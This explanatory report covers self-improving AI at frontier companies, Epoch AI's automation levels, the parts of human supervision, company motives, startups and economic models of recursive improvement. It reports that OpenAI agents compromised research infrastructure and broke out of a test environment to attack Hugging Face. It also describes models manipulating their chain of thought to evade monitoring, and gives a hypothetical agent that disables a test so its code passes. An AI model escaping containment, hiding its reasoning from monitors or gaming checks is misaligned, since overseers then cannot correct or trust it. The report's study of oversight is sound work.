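# Self-improving AI and the loss of human supervision in AI companies

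## What self-improving AI and human supervision mean

An AI system is self-improving if its work makes itself or its successor more capable. The term covers systems ranging from a chatbot that writes a few lines of training code to one that would design, train and release a new model with no people involved. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now use each generation of their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, to help build the next. Some observers take this as a sign that fully automated AI research is on its way, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

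Human supervision, or oversight, means that people understand and check the work of an AI system and can stop or change it. When people did all the work of building a model, much of this supervision happened as they worked. An engineer who writes training code knows what it does, and a researcher who runs an experiment by hand sees when something looks odd. An agent is an AI model that uses tools such as a code editor or a browser to carry out a task over many steps. When an agent writes the code and runs the experiments, somebody has to learn these things separately, which takes up some of the time the agent saved.

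### How a company makes a frontier model

The work starts with researchers choosing ideas that might improve the next model, such as a new source of training data or a change to the network's design. People keep more control over this stage than over most others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, states that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

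The next step is to write code to test the idea. People used to write this code themselves and now mostly check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. Claude also automatically checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged.

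Researchers then test ideas on small models and scale up the ones that work, because a full training run costs too much for trial and error. Agents can now code, debug and monitor these experiments themselves, which leaves people increasingly in the role of research director, as Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* puts it.

Ideas that survive go into the main training run. Thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model first learns from a vast body of text. Later training shapes its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. Nobody sets the parameters by hand, so during a run people mostly follow graphs, wait for alarms and restart what breaks. Some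 of this work is moving to agents. OpenAI found that their use for monitoring runs rose notably between January and August 2026.

Teams then test the finished model for its capabilities and for dangerous behaviour, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it. OpenAI says people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. But companies use models in their own research before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment, so an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor.

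OpenAI and Anthropic are describing themselves in these accounts. A statement that engineers review the code also leaves open how closely they read it.

### Four things called self-improvement

People use "self-improvement" for at least four activities, and these differ a great deal in how much they leave for a person to do.

The most modest form of self-improvement is a model revising its own answer. For example, a user asks for a proof, and the model drafts one, checks it for errors and writes a better version. The model's parameters don't change, so the next user starts with the same model.

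An AI agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that holds its instructions, memory and tools. The agent can also rewrite parts of that program. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites existing agents that rewrite their own code and then test whether the new version works. These changes last beyond one conversation, but the underlying model may stay the same, which limits how much better tools can improve the agent.

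Large AI companies now use AI to help people build its successor. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that runs on the company's Gemini models, found better ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the computation in a training run. Hindustan Times reports that this sped up Gemini's training by 1%. Gemini therefore helped with its own training, but people at Google chose the problem and put the result to use.

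Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one in turn. In full RSI, the loop would run with no human work. AI would have to do every job involved, including some that are nothing like programming. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised. Each new system would also have to be able to build its own successor without human help. No AI model can do this today.

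There is no sharp border between AI that helps people build its successor and full recursive self-improvement. A company can hand over one task after another to AI without ever deciding to remove people from the process, and human supervision can shrink just as gradually.

### Where the idea came from

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity needs to make only if it were docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, a condition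 people often omit when they retell the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, later coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can understand and rewrite its own design. A seed AI needs only enough skill at improving itself to start the process, so it can begin at a much lower level than Good's ultraintelligent machine and need not surpass humans at first.

In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished three kinds of software, and the distinction still helps to sort claims about self-improving AI. Self-modifying software changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, as when a program scrambles its code to make copying harder. Self-improving software gets better within a fixed design, for example by tuning its own settings, and stops improving when it reaches the limits of that design. Recursively self-improving software also gets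 better at improving, so each version is better than the last at designing the next one.

Yampolskiy's distinction is stricter than much current usage. The ReSI system that Zheng and colleagues built attacks a language model to find its weaknesses, trains the model to resist those attacks, and then repeats the process on the trained model. They say they use "recursive" in a bounded sense, because only the target model changes from round to round, while the search procedure and the evaluation stay fixed. Yampolskiy would class that as self-improvement rather than recursive self-improvement.

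Current practice at AI companies also looks more like Good's description than Yudkowsky's. Claude writes code that trains another model rather than rewriting its own parameters, and people at the company still choose most of the goals.

### How companies use the term

An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that the leading companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Some use the term whenever AI contributes to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the job fully autonomously. RSI in the looser sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

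Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) can differ even within a single company. In June 2026 Anthropic defined RSI as a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and wrote that "we are not there yet". In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the term to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Much of the change between the two statements is in the definition, so they don't by themselves show that Anthropic crossed a threshold over the summer.

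OpenAI distinguishes "progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement), which it describes as already under way, from "full RSI", which it says it does not yet know how to reach safely. Elon Musk has said that each of xAI's Grok models is built by the one before it, but he concedes that the process is not yet fully automated, the Los Angeles Times reports. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies the term more broadly to models that go on learning after their training ends, which a model could do without designing a successor.

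Whether a company "has" RSI therefore says little until one knows which tasks its AI performs and which ones people have kept.

### Epoch AI's automation levels

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a scale that makes this question easier to answer. Its paper *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, uses a method from labour economics. O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks, but its entries are far too broad for this purpose. One listed task for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly the whole job.

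Denain, Kwon and Ho instead list more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. They rate each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The table shows all six levels for one task, finding out why a training run crashed. These examples are illustrations and do not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does | Example: a training run has crashed |
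|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All the work | An engineer reads the logs and tests possible causes herself |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Works as before | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of it and reviews everything | She pastes in a log, the chatbot suggests suspects, and she tests them |
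| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces | An agent writes and runs the tests she asks for, and she chooses the next one |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves | She hands over the incident, the agent finds a cause and a fix, and she approves it |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing | The agent notices the crash, repairs the cause and restarts the run unasked |

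Anthropic describes an incident that fits level 4 fairly well. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days of ordinary work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at level 5 an AI system would also identify the problem and deploy the solution itself. Anthropic rates 26% of its AI research at level 4 and none at level 5.

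The step from level 3 to level 4 matters more for supervision than its size on the scale suggests. At level 3 a person joins the pieces together, which she can hardly do without knowing what each piece is for, whereas at level 4 she can approve a result because it appears to work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition of "leads" requires a person to supervise and approve, but not to understand. The scale measures how far AI research is automated, so two teams at the same level could supervise their agents very differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports the share of research that AI performs separately from the oversight of its agents.

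Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI published the post as their own view. They do not claim to know which tasks AI would have to take over before an intelligence explosion could begin. Some tasks may disappear. AI systems might never need to write each other a memo of key findings, for example. A list based on how people work now could also leave out a route to better models that no human team would take.

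### The parts of human supervision

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make training code run faster, and the agent does this partly by switching off a test that the new code would have failed. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The researcher needs four things to supervise this work.

She has to understand the work, which means knowing what the test was for and what the new code does. She does not have to explain what happens among the model's parameters, which nobody in the industry can fully do. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits with a similar standard. Staff would have to explain, without help from AI, the design, the behaviour of the code and the process that produced it, but not the root causes of a model's behaviour. The knowledge may also be spread over a team, provided that each key aspect has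 a responsible person who understands it.

A human supervisor has to notice a problem, or something has to bring it to her attention. Automatic checks help. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users, but would have missed the rest.

A human supervisor needs time to act before altered code shapes a trained model. After that, the company may have to retrain the model, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that a resulting flaw may be impossible to detect.

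Finally, she needs the authority to stop the work, even when stopping is expensive. OpenAI used that authority on July 20, 2026, to shut down the service that ran its training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The order worked, but it came too late to prevent the compromise. An order may also cover only part of the work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% the following week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

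A person is formally "in the loop" when a process cannot continue without her approval. This gives her authority but doesn't ensure that she can review the work properly, most simply because there may be too much of it. By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer once spent an hour a day reading the changes she approved, reading them with the same care would now take eight hours. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read all of them. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI produces work that experts could not follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

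Companies respond with supervision by exception, in which people look only at the work that an automatic monitor flags. Mint reports that one monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. This may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but people's ability to notice a problem then depends on how well the monitor chooses, and a person who sees only flagged cases gets little sense of what ordinary work looks like. People also have less time to act, because agents can finish in half an hour a task that takes a person several hours.

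Managers have always signed off on work they did not fully understand, but there was usually an employee who did understand it and could answer questions. If one agent did the work and another reviewed it, there may be no such person. Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. Their claim is too strong for a trivial change with a reliable test, but much more persuasive for a change to how a company trains its next model.

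A company can prove that someone has authority by pointing to its rules, but the other parts of supervision need testing. To test whether a company would notice a problem, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing an AI system to sabotage experiments and checking whether the oversight already in use would catch it. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors. In their own audits, the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent examiner, as in a thesis defence, and development of that work stops if they cannot.

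## Why companies are building it, in their own documents

Companies have explained in blog posts, funding announcements and executives' essays why they want AI to do more of the work of building AI. These documents are good evidence of a company's stated aims, and a signed contract or closed funding round also shows that somebody takes those aims seriously enough to pay for them. But the documents cannot show that the product works. For example, *Investing in Mirendil* (Bornstein and Aubakirova, 2026), which announces the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's investment in a startup in this field, includes a notice that the firm has not independently verified information from the companies it funds.

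An awkward admission in these documents is more credible than an attractive promise, because the documents are written with particular readers in mind. An investor's post has to make a young company sound like a good bet, while OpenAI also writes for regulators and the public.

### The reasons companies give

Companies and their investors give five main reasons: to outpace rivals, to expand research by buying computing power instead of hiring, to sell discoveries in science and medicine, to automate safety research, and to have defences ready if somebody else builds dangerous AI first.

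**Outpacing rivals.** In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that the company steers its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He stressed that this did not make greatly accelerating AI research the right choice for the field as a whole. When a company has its own reasons to pursue something that may not be the right choice for everyone, game theorists study the situation as a race.

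Investors in the startups are more optimistic about it. In *Mirendil*, written for the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, Hamid (2026) expects the lab that automates AI research to build something that can keep improving itself towards any goal. The startup Recursive Superintelligence calls recursive self-improvement (RSI) the "fastest path to superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, traces the enthusiasm to a worry that adding data, chips and parameters no longer improves models as steeply as it did. On this view, RSI is the boldest candidate for the next source of growth, and investors can still buy in early. Pachocki, whose company is also investing in automated research, does not share the worry. He thinks AI keeps getting smarter as companies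 train it on larger computers, and he regards automated research as a more dramatic form of the same scaling.

**Computing power instead of hiring.** To double its researchers, a company has to find and persuade scarce candidates, but it can double its agents by buying more chips. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, said, "For us, it's less about headcount and more about agent count" (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*). Recursive's spending reflects this. In July, when it had about 25 employees, it signed a contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, worth 63% of the money it had raised. Recursive says it will never sign a smaller contract.

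Discovery Loop, a startup led by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, makes a similar case. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that its 43 people already run experiments on a scale comparable with that of much larger organisations. Inc. Russia reports that the startup Mirendil is betting on a cheaper, more automated way of developing models, partly because it has far less money and computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic.

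Firms that sell computing power gain whether or not self-improving AI works. In Amazon's press release *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), AWS executive Jason Bennett said that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". The chipmaker Nvidia has invested in Recursive and Mirendil, and the venture arm of its competitor AMD has invested in Recursive. These investments are better evidence that the chipmakers expect to sell chips than that AI will succeed in improving itself.

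**Discoveries in science and medicine.** The venture capital firm GV, an investor in Recursive, describes the company's two-stage plan in *Recursive Superintelligence*. Recursive first wants to build a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" and use it for AI research. It then plans to use this "Eureka machine" to develop new therapies, batteries and fusion power. In a conference talk, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) promised a machine that would eventually make "pretty much all future inventions for humanity". This is very close to I. J. Good's idea of a last invention, but it omits Good's condition that the machine be docile.

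Dean's plan also puts automating AI research before cures and batteries. Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the experiment, evaluating the result and learning from it. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) reports that the company will begin with machine learning, and that Dean suggested the method could later apply to nearly all of the 14 grand challenges set by the US National Academy of Engineering. OpenAI has made a similar choice. Pachocki wrote that it could make its models better at mathematical research in particular, but gives this a lower priority because RSI and automated safety research seem more urgent.

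**Automating safety research.** Alignment, the main problem in safety research, means getting a model to do what people intend and to keep to human values in situations it never encountered in training. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. Pachocki adds that past advances in alignment came out of general progress in AI. For example, better reasoning models made it possible to monitor the reasoning they write down. He also argues that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations, and he doubts that they will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

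This is a good argument for automating alignment research. It supports automating the rest of AI research only if the two can't be separated, and Pachocki's examples show that they have been intertwined, but not that they have to be. People would also need to be able to check the results, since a misaligned model might produce bad alignment research. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this motive counts at OpenAI. The company's September figures sort its agents' work into phases such as building and analysing, but don't show how much of it served safety.

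Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, draw a different conclusion from the same concern. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, calls self-improvement "fraught with danger" and proposes "co-improvement" instead. Developers would train AI specifically to work with human researchers at every stage, from the first idea to the experiment. They expect this to speed up research too, and think it is more achievable than self-improvement. If they are right, a company can speed up safety research without removing people from it. This is a position paper, however, and does not commit Meta to anything.

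**One reason is the fear that somebody else will build powerful AI first.** Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI. He expects agents that can break into all but the most secure computer systems, expects some of these agents to pursue their own aims, and thinks that only powerful, aligned AI could stop them in real time. In a Fortune analysis, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) calls this argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is to build more powerful AI.

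The argument for building AI as a defence isn't circular if a company is sure that dangerous AI will arrive whatever it does. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and they see the model it builds for defence as a threat. The danger may also come from a company's own AI. In July 2026, two months before Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness.

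Anthropic has said that it would slow or temporarily pause its development work if its competitors verifiably did the same, the Los Angeles Times reports. Huxiu reports that a British state fund for AI invested in the startup Ineffable Intelligence, and it interprets the investments of Chinese state-backed funds partly as an attempt to secure a place for China's AI industry. In September, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, publicly called recursive self-improvement (RSI) the technical route to superintelligence and said that the company's Qwen team was exploring it.

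### OpenAI's target for 2028

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) interprets the second target as an AI that handles entire research projects autonomously.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target by its own measurements and was making strong progress towards the second, now due by March 2028. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It set no comparable test for the second target, the researcher, so it will have wide discretion in 2028 to decide whether it has succeeded.

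The role of people in the second target is just as unclear. OpenAI describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision", while Kahn describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person who reads a summary once a week is supervising in some sense.

OpenAI admitted that it does not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely. It also wrote that its reasons for automating research do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI, and that the decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices.

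Pachocki's essay, published the same day, explains part of the difficulty. Current models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, as they work. OpenAI monitors these steps for signs of misbehaviour and tries not to reward or punish them in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and the company often has to supervise those messages in training. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at top speed "for much longer", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

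These admissions carry some weight because OpenAI's critics can use them against the company. Pachocki lists finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop among the company's top priorities, alongside building the automated researcher. So OpenAI still has to work out how to provide the promised human supervision of the 2028 system, and it has to do so by the system's target date.

### Musk and Suleyman

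Elon Musk has been less troubled by the prospect. The Los Angeles Times reports that in March 2026 he said "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop" as his company xAI improves its Grok models. He thought full automation might come by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described a different aim in a 2025 essay. His "humanist superintelligence" would serve people and would not be "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

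Musk described how xAI builds its models, while Suleyman described what kind of AI Microsoft wants to end up with, so their statements don't necessarily conflict. A company could use a highly automated process to build a carefully limited product, or have people write every line of code for a very autonomous one. Suleyman's statement would be more relevant to supervision if he had also said which parts of model development Microsoft intends to keep under human control. Musk's statement is more specific because it includes a date, but his forecast is not evidence that xAI can meet that date.

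### The startups

Automating research is one project among many at OpenAI and Microsoft, but several startups have raised money mainly to do it. Reports of their funding sometimes appear before the deals close, so the table lists only completed rounds.

| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Released by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive Superintelligence | $650 million, announced in May 2026 | $4.65 billion | Benchmark results in June, the coding model Flint in October |
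| Mirendil | $200 million in June 2026, $1 billion in November | $1 billion in June | A system called Fern, in private testing |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion, announced in December 2026 | Not disclosed | No product; early results for a few companies |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Not stated by Huxiu | No product as of October |

GV and The Decoder report the same figures for Recursive. SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) and Dina's *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (2026) give the same amount and valuation for Mirendil's first round. Chen's *Mirendil's $1 Billion Series A* and the jobs site Simplify agree on the second round. Inc. Russia reported talks at a $5 billion valuation in September, before the deal closed. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*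 gives the same sum as Dean. The amount for Ineffable Intelligence comes from Huxiu alone.

The rounds in the table add up to $4.15 billion. Huxiu's wider count, which it describes as incomplete, had passed $5 billion for the year by mid-October, before Mirendil's second round. Any such total depends on which companies count as working on RSI.

#### Recursive Superintelligence

"Instead of relying on human engineers" to design improvements by hand, GV writes, Recursive is building a system that finds its own limitations, writes its own benchmarks and rewrites its own code. A system that writes its own benchmarks influences what counts as an improvement, so people would have to supervise the tests as well as the work. In the AWS press release, Socher said that the company's advantage would compound "as our research loops run autonomously". Both announcements promise that the system will improve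 itself safely, and GV credits the founders with work on automated safety testing, but neither announcement defines what part people would play in the loop.

Recursive has published more than the other startups in the table. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports record results on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and writing faster code for graphics chips. According to the AWS press release, one result beat a record set over two years of human competition. All three tasks give the system a clear number to improve, and Pachocki observes that current methods generally do best on abilities that are easy to measure.

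Flint followed on October 21. It is a free coding model small enough to run on a laptop, and Recursive says that its automated research system, also called the Eureka Machine, helped build nearly every part of it. *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a small team of people and agents finished it in under four months. According to Infobae's *Una startup liberó un modelo de IA* (2026), the machine started from a design with 35 billion parameters, tried different configurations and settled on one with 40 billion, of which only 2.5 billion are active for each word. The machine then compressed the model's output layer more than usual and trained the compressed version to imitate the more precise one. In Recursive's own tests, this lowered performance by only 0.7 points.

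Recursive also measured Flint's coding scores itself, although Wired tried the model for several days and found that it handled ordinary programming requests smoothly. Anyone can download Flint and test how well it codes, but outsiders can't tell from the download how much of it the Eureka Machine made or which decisions people took. Flint is evidence of automated research but not of a closed loop, because it is a small coding model rather than a better Eureka Machine. It therefore weakens Huxiu's claim, published a week before the release, that Recursive had no verifiable research results, but not Huxiu's claim in the same piece that no company had closed the loop.

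#### Mirendil

Mirendil plans to sell automated AI research to other organisations because it sees a market for what the large labs hold back. In December 2025, its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic, where Mehta had built the first version of the company's automated research platform. Bornstein and Aubakirova argue that the large labs have little reason to sell such platforms to competitors, and point out that Anthropic blocked advanced AI research in its Fable 5 release, alongside bioweapons and cyberattacks.

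Its investors present reduced human involvement as part of the appeal. Bornstein and Aubakirova write that the system should "make more and more progress without human intervention", and that research teams need a cultural shift if their mission is to replace themselves. Hamid promises a "more autonomous" research process and sums up the business as "The loop is the product." These are the investors' words, but Inc. Russia similarly describes the company's aim as models that improve themselves with minimal human participation.

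The intended customers make supervision harder still. Neyshabur calls the idea "AI for AI for science", and Dina gives the example of a university biology lab that builds a model to find drug targets without a machine-learning team. Such a lab could judge whether the suggested targets made biological sense, but it would have nobody who could follow how the system had trained the model. For now this is mostly a plan. Fern was still in private testing in November, and Inc. Russia's sources expected the company's flagship model by early 2027.

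#### Discovery Loop

Discovery Loop will use its systems to speed up its own work before it offers them to anyone else. It says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. That number doesn't show how many of the loops improved anything, or who checked them. Dean claims that each member of his team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, but Infobae notes that he gave no data for this.

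His language about people is gentler than Mirendil's. He describes systems that enable researchers and engineers to solve more complex problems, so people have a place in his account as users. The company is a public benefit corporation, which legally commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. Neither his description nor the company's legal form makes clear what the engineers would check while agents improve the company's models.

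#### Ineffable, Ricursive and Noeri

David Silver, a central figure in building DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence. Huxiu counts it among the RSI companies but quotes nothing from it about human involvement. Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company from Recursive, belongs to Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led Google's AlphaChip project, which used AI to design chips. Huxiu lists chips as one route to RSI, with AI improving the hardware that trains the next AI.

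Noeri shows that a company can also sell self-improving AI that people supervise. Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin founded it, and it has raised $110 million. Its system studies how a business works and improves the instructions, tools and sometimes the models that the business uses. In its press release, Noeri promises that every change comes with an explanation and goes to a person for approval, "much like a code review". The four companies in the table make no commitment this firm in their announcements. But Noeri adapts AI to particular jobs within a company, so this doesn't show that a frontier lab could send every change to a person.

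## What theory predicts about the loop and its supervision

A better AI can do more research, but researchers find the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work. Whether the loop speeds up or stalls depends on which effect is stronger. Investors in these startups expect it to speed up, with each system producing a better one sooner than the last. Economists have studied the same opposing effects in industries from farming to computer chips, and some have now applied their models to AI.

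### When a loop speeds itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask about "self-sustaining acceleration" rather than RSI, a disputed term. They mean AI progress that keeps getting faster even when nobody adds more researchers or chips. Fully automating research would not be enough to produce this, because even fully automated research slows down if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

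In their model, A stands for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a company can train an equally capable AI model with half the computing power. A affects its own growth in two ways. Past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which help find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call the second effect the core feedback loop. They add the two effects to find how much faster improvements arrive when A is 1% higher. If improvements arrive more than 1% faster, A's yearly percentage growth rate rises. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, the rate stays constant, and if the increase is less than 1%, the rate falls.

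A simplified version shows how much depends on this threshold. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A because more efficient software lets the same chips do more work. The equation then reduces to:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Here λ is the return to research effort and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the previous one if λ = 1.2, and 15% more if λ = 0.8. The table shows the doubling times for an imaginary company whose first doubling takes a year.

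| Doubling of A | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 12 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

With λ = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. This is an intelligence explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. In practice, something would run out first. But even the first ten doublings take more than three times as long at λ = 0.8 as at λ = 1.2, and nobody has measured λ for AI research precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

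### Why present feedback seems too weak

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated what the loop would require at AI companies. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, algorithmic efficiency and the research effort behind it have each roughly tripled every year. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score. To sustain the loop without more staff or chips, those 7 points would have to make AI useful enough to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

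Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The gain per point over the past two years seems to have been smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's models then gained about 16 points, and staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. At this rate, a year's gain in efficiency would not even double research effort, and progress would slow unless the company kept hiring and buying chips.

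The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a twofold gain would be worth only about 4% per point. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold when every stage of training is counted. Using that number in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average, and they believe the value of an extra point has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

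*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a separate model with a similar threshold, in which rapid improvement in AI models is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop. A company that spends more on chips can improve its models faster without strengthening the feedback. A loop that has crossed the threshold may also improve models at an ordinary pace for a while, because better models take time to produce the next improvement.

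### What could hold the loop back

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI can do eight weeks of that work ten times faster. Those eight weeks shrink to 0.8 and the other two stay the same, so the project now takes 2.8 weeks, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so it could never be more than five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

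Experiments are one step that could slow the loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Agents can propose experiments quickly, but they still need chips to run them. More capable agents might need fewer experiments, but attempts to measure how far thinking can replace computing power have been inconclusive. Some algorithmic improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a company would need bigger runs to get most of the benefit. A shortage of good training data could slow the loop too.

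These limits can ease because a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips and data. This creates a second, slower feedback loop. One obstacle to it is local opposition, which contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If the code that runs on a company's chips already achieves half of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples and leaves the rest to people. In a METR test on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per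 run.

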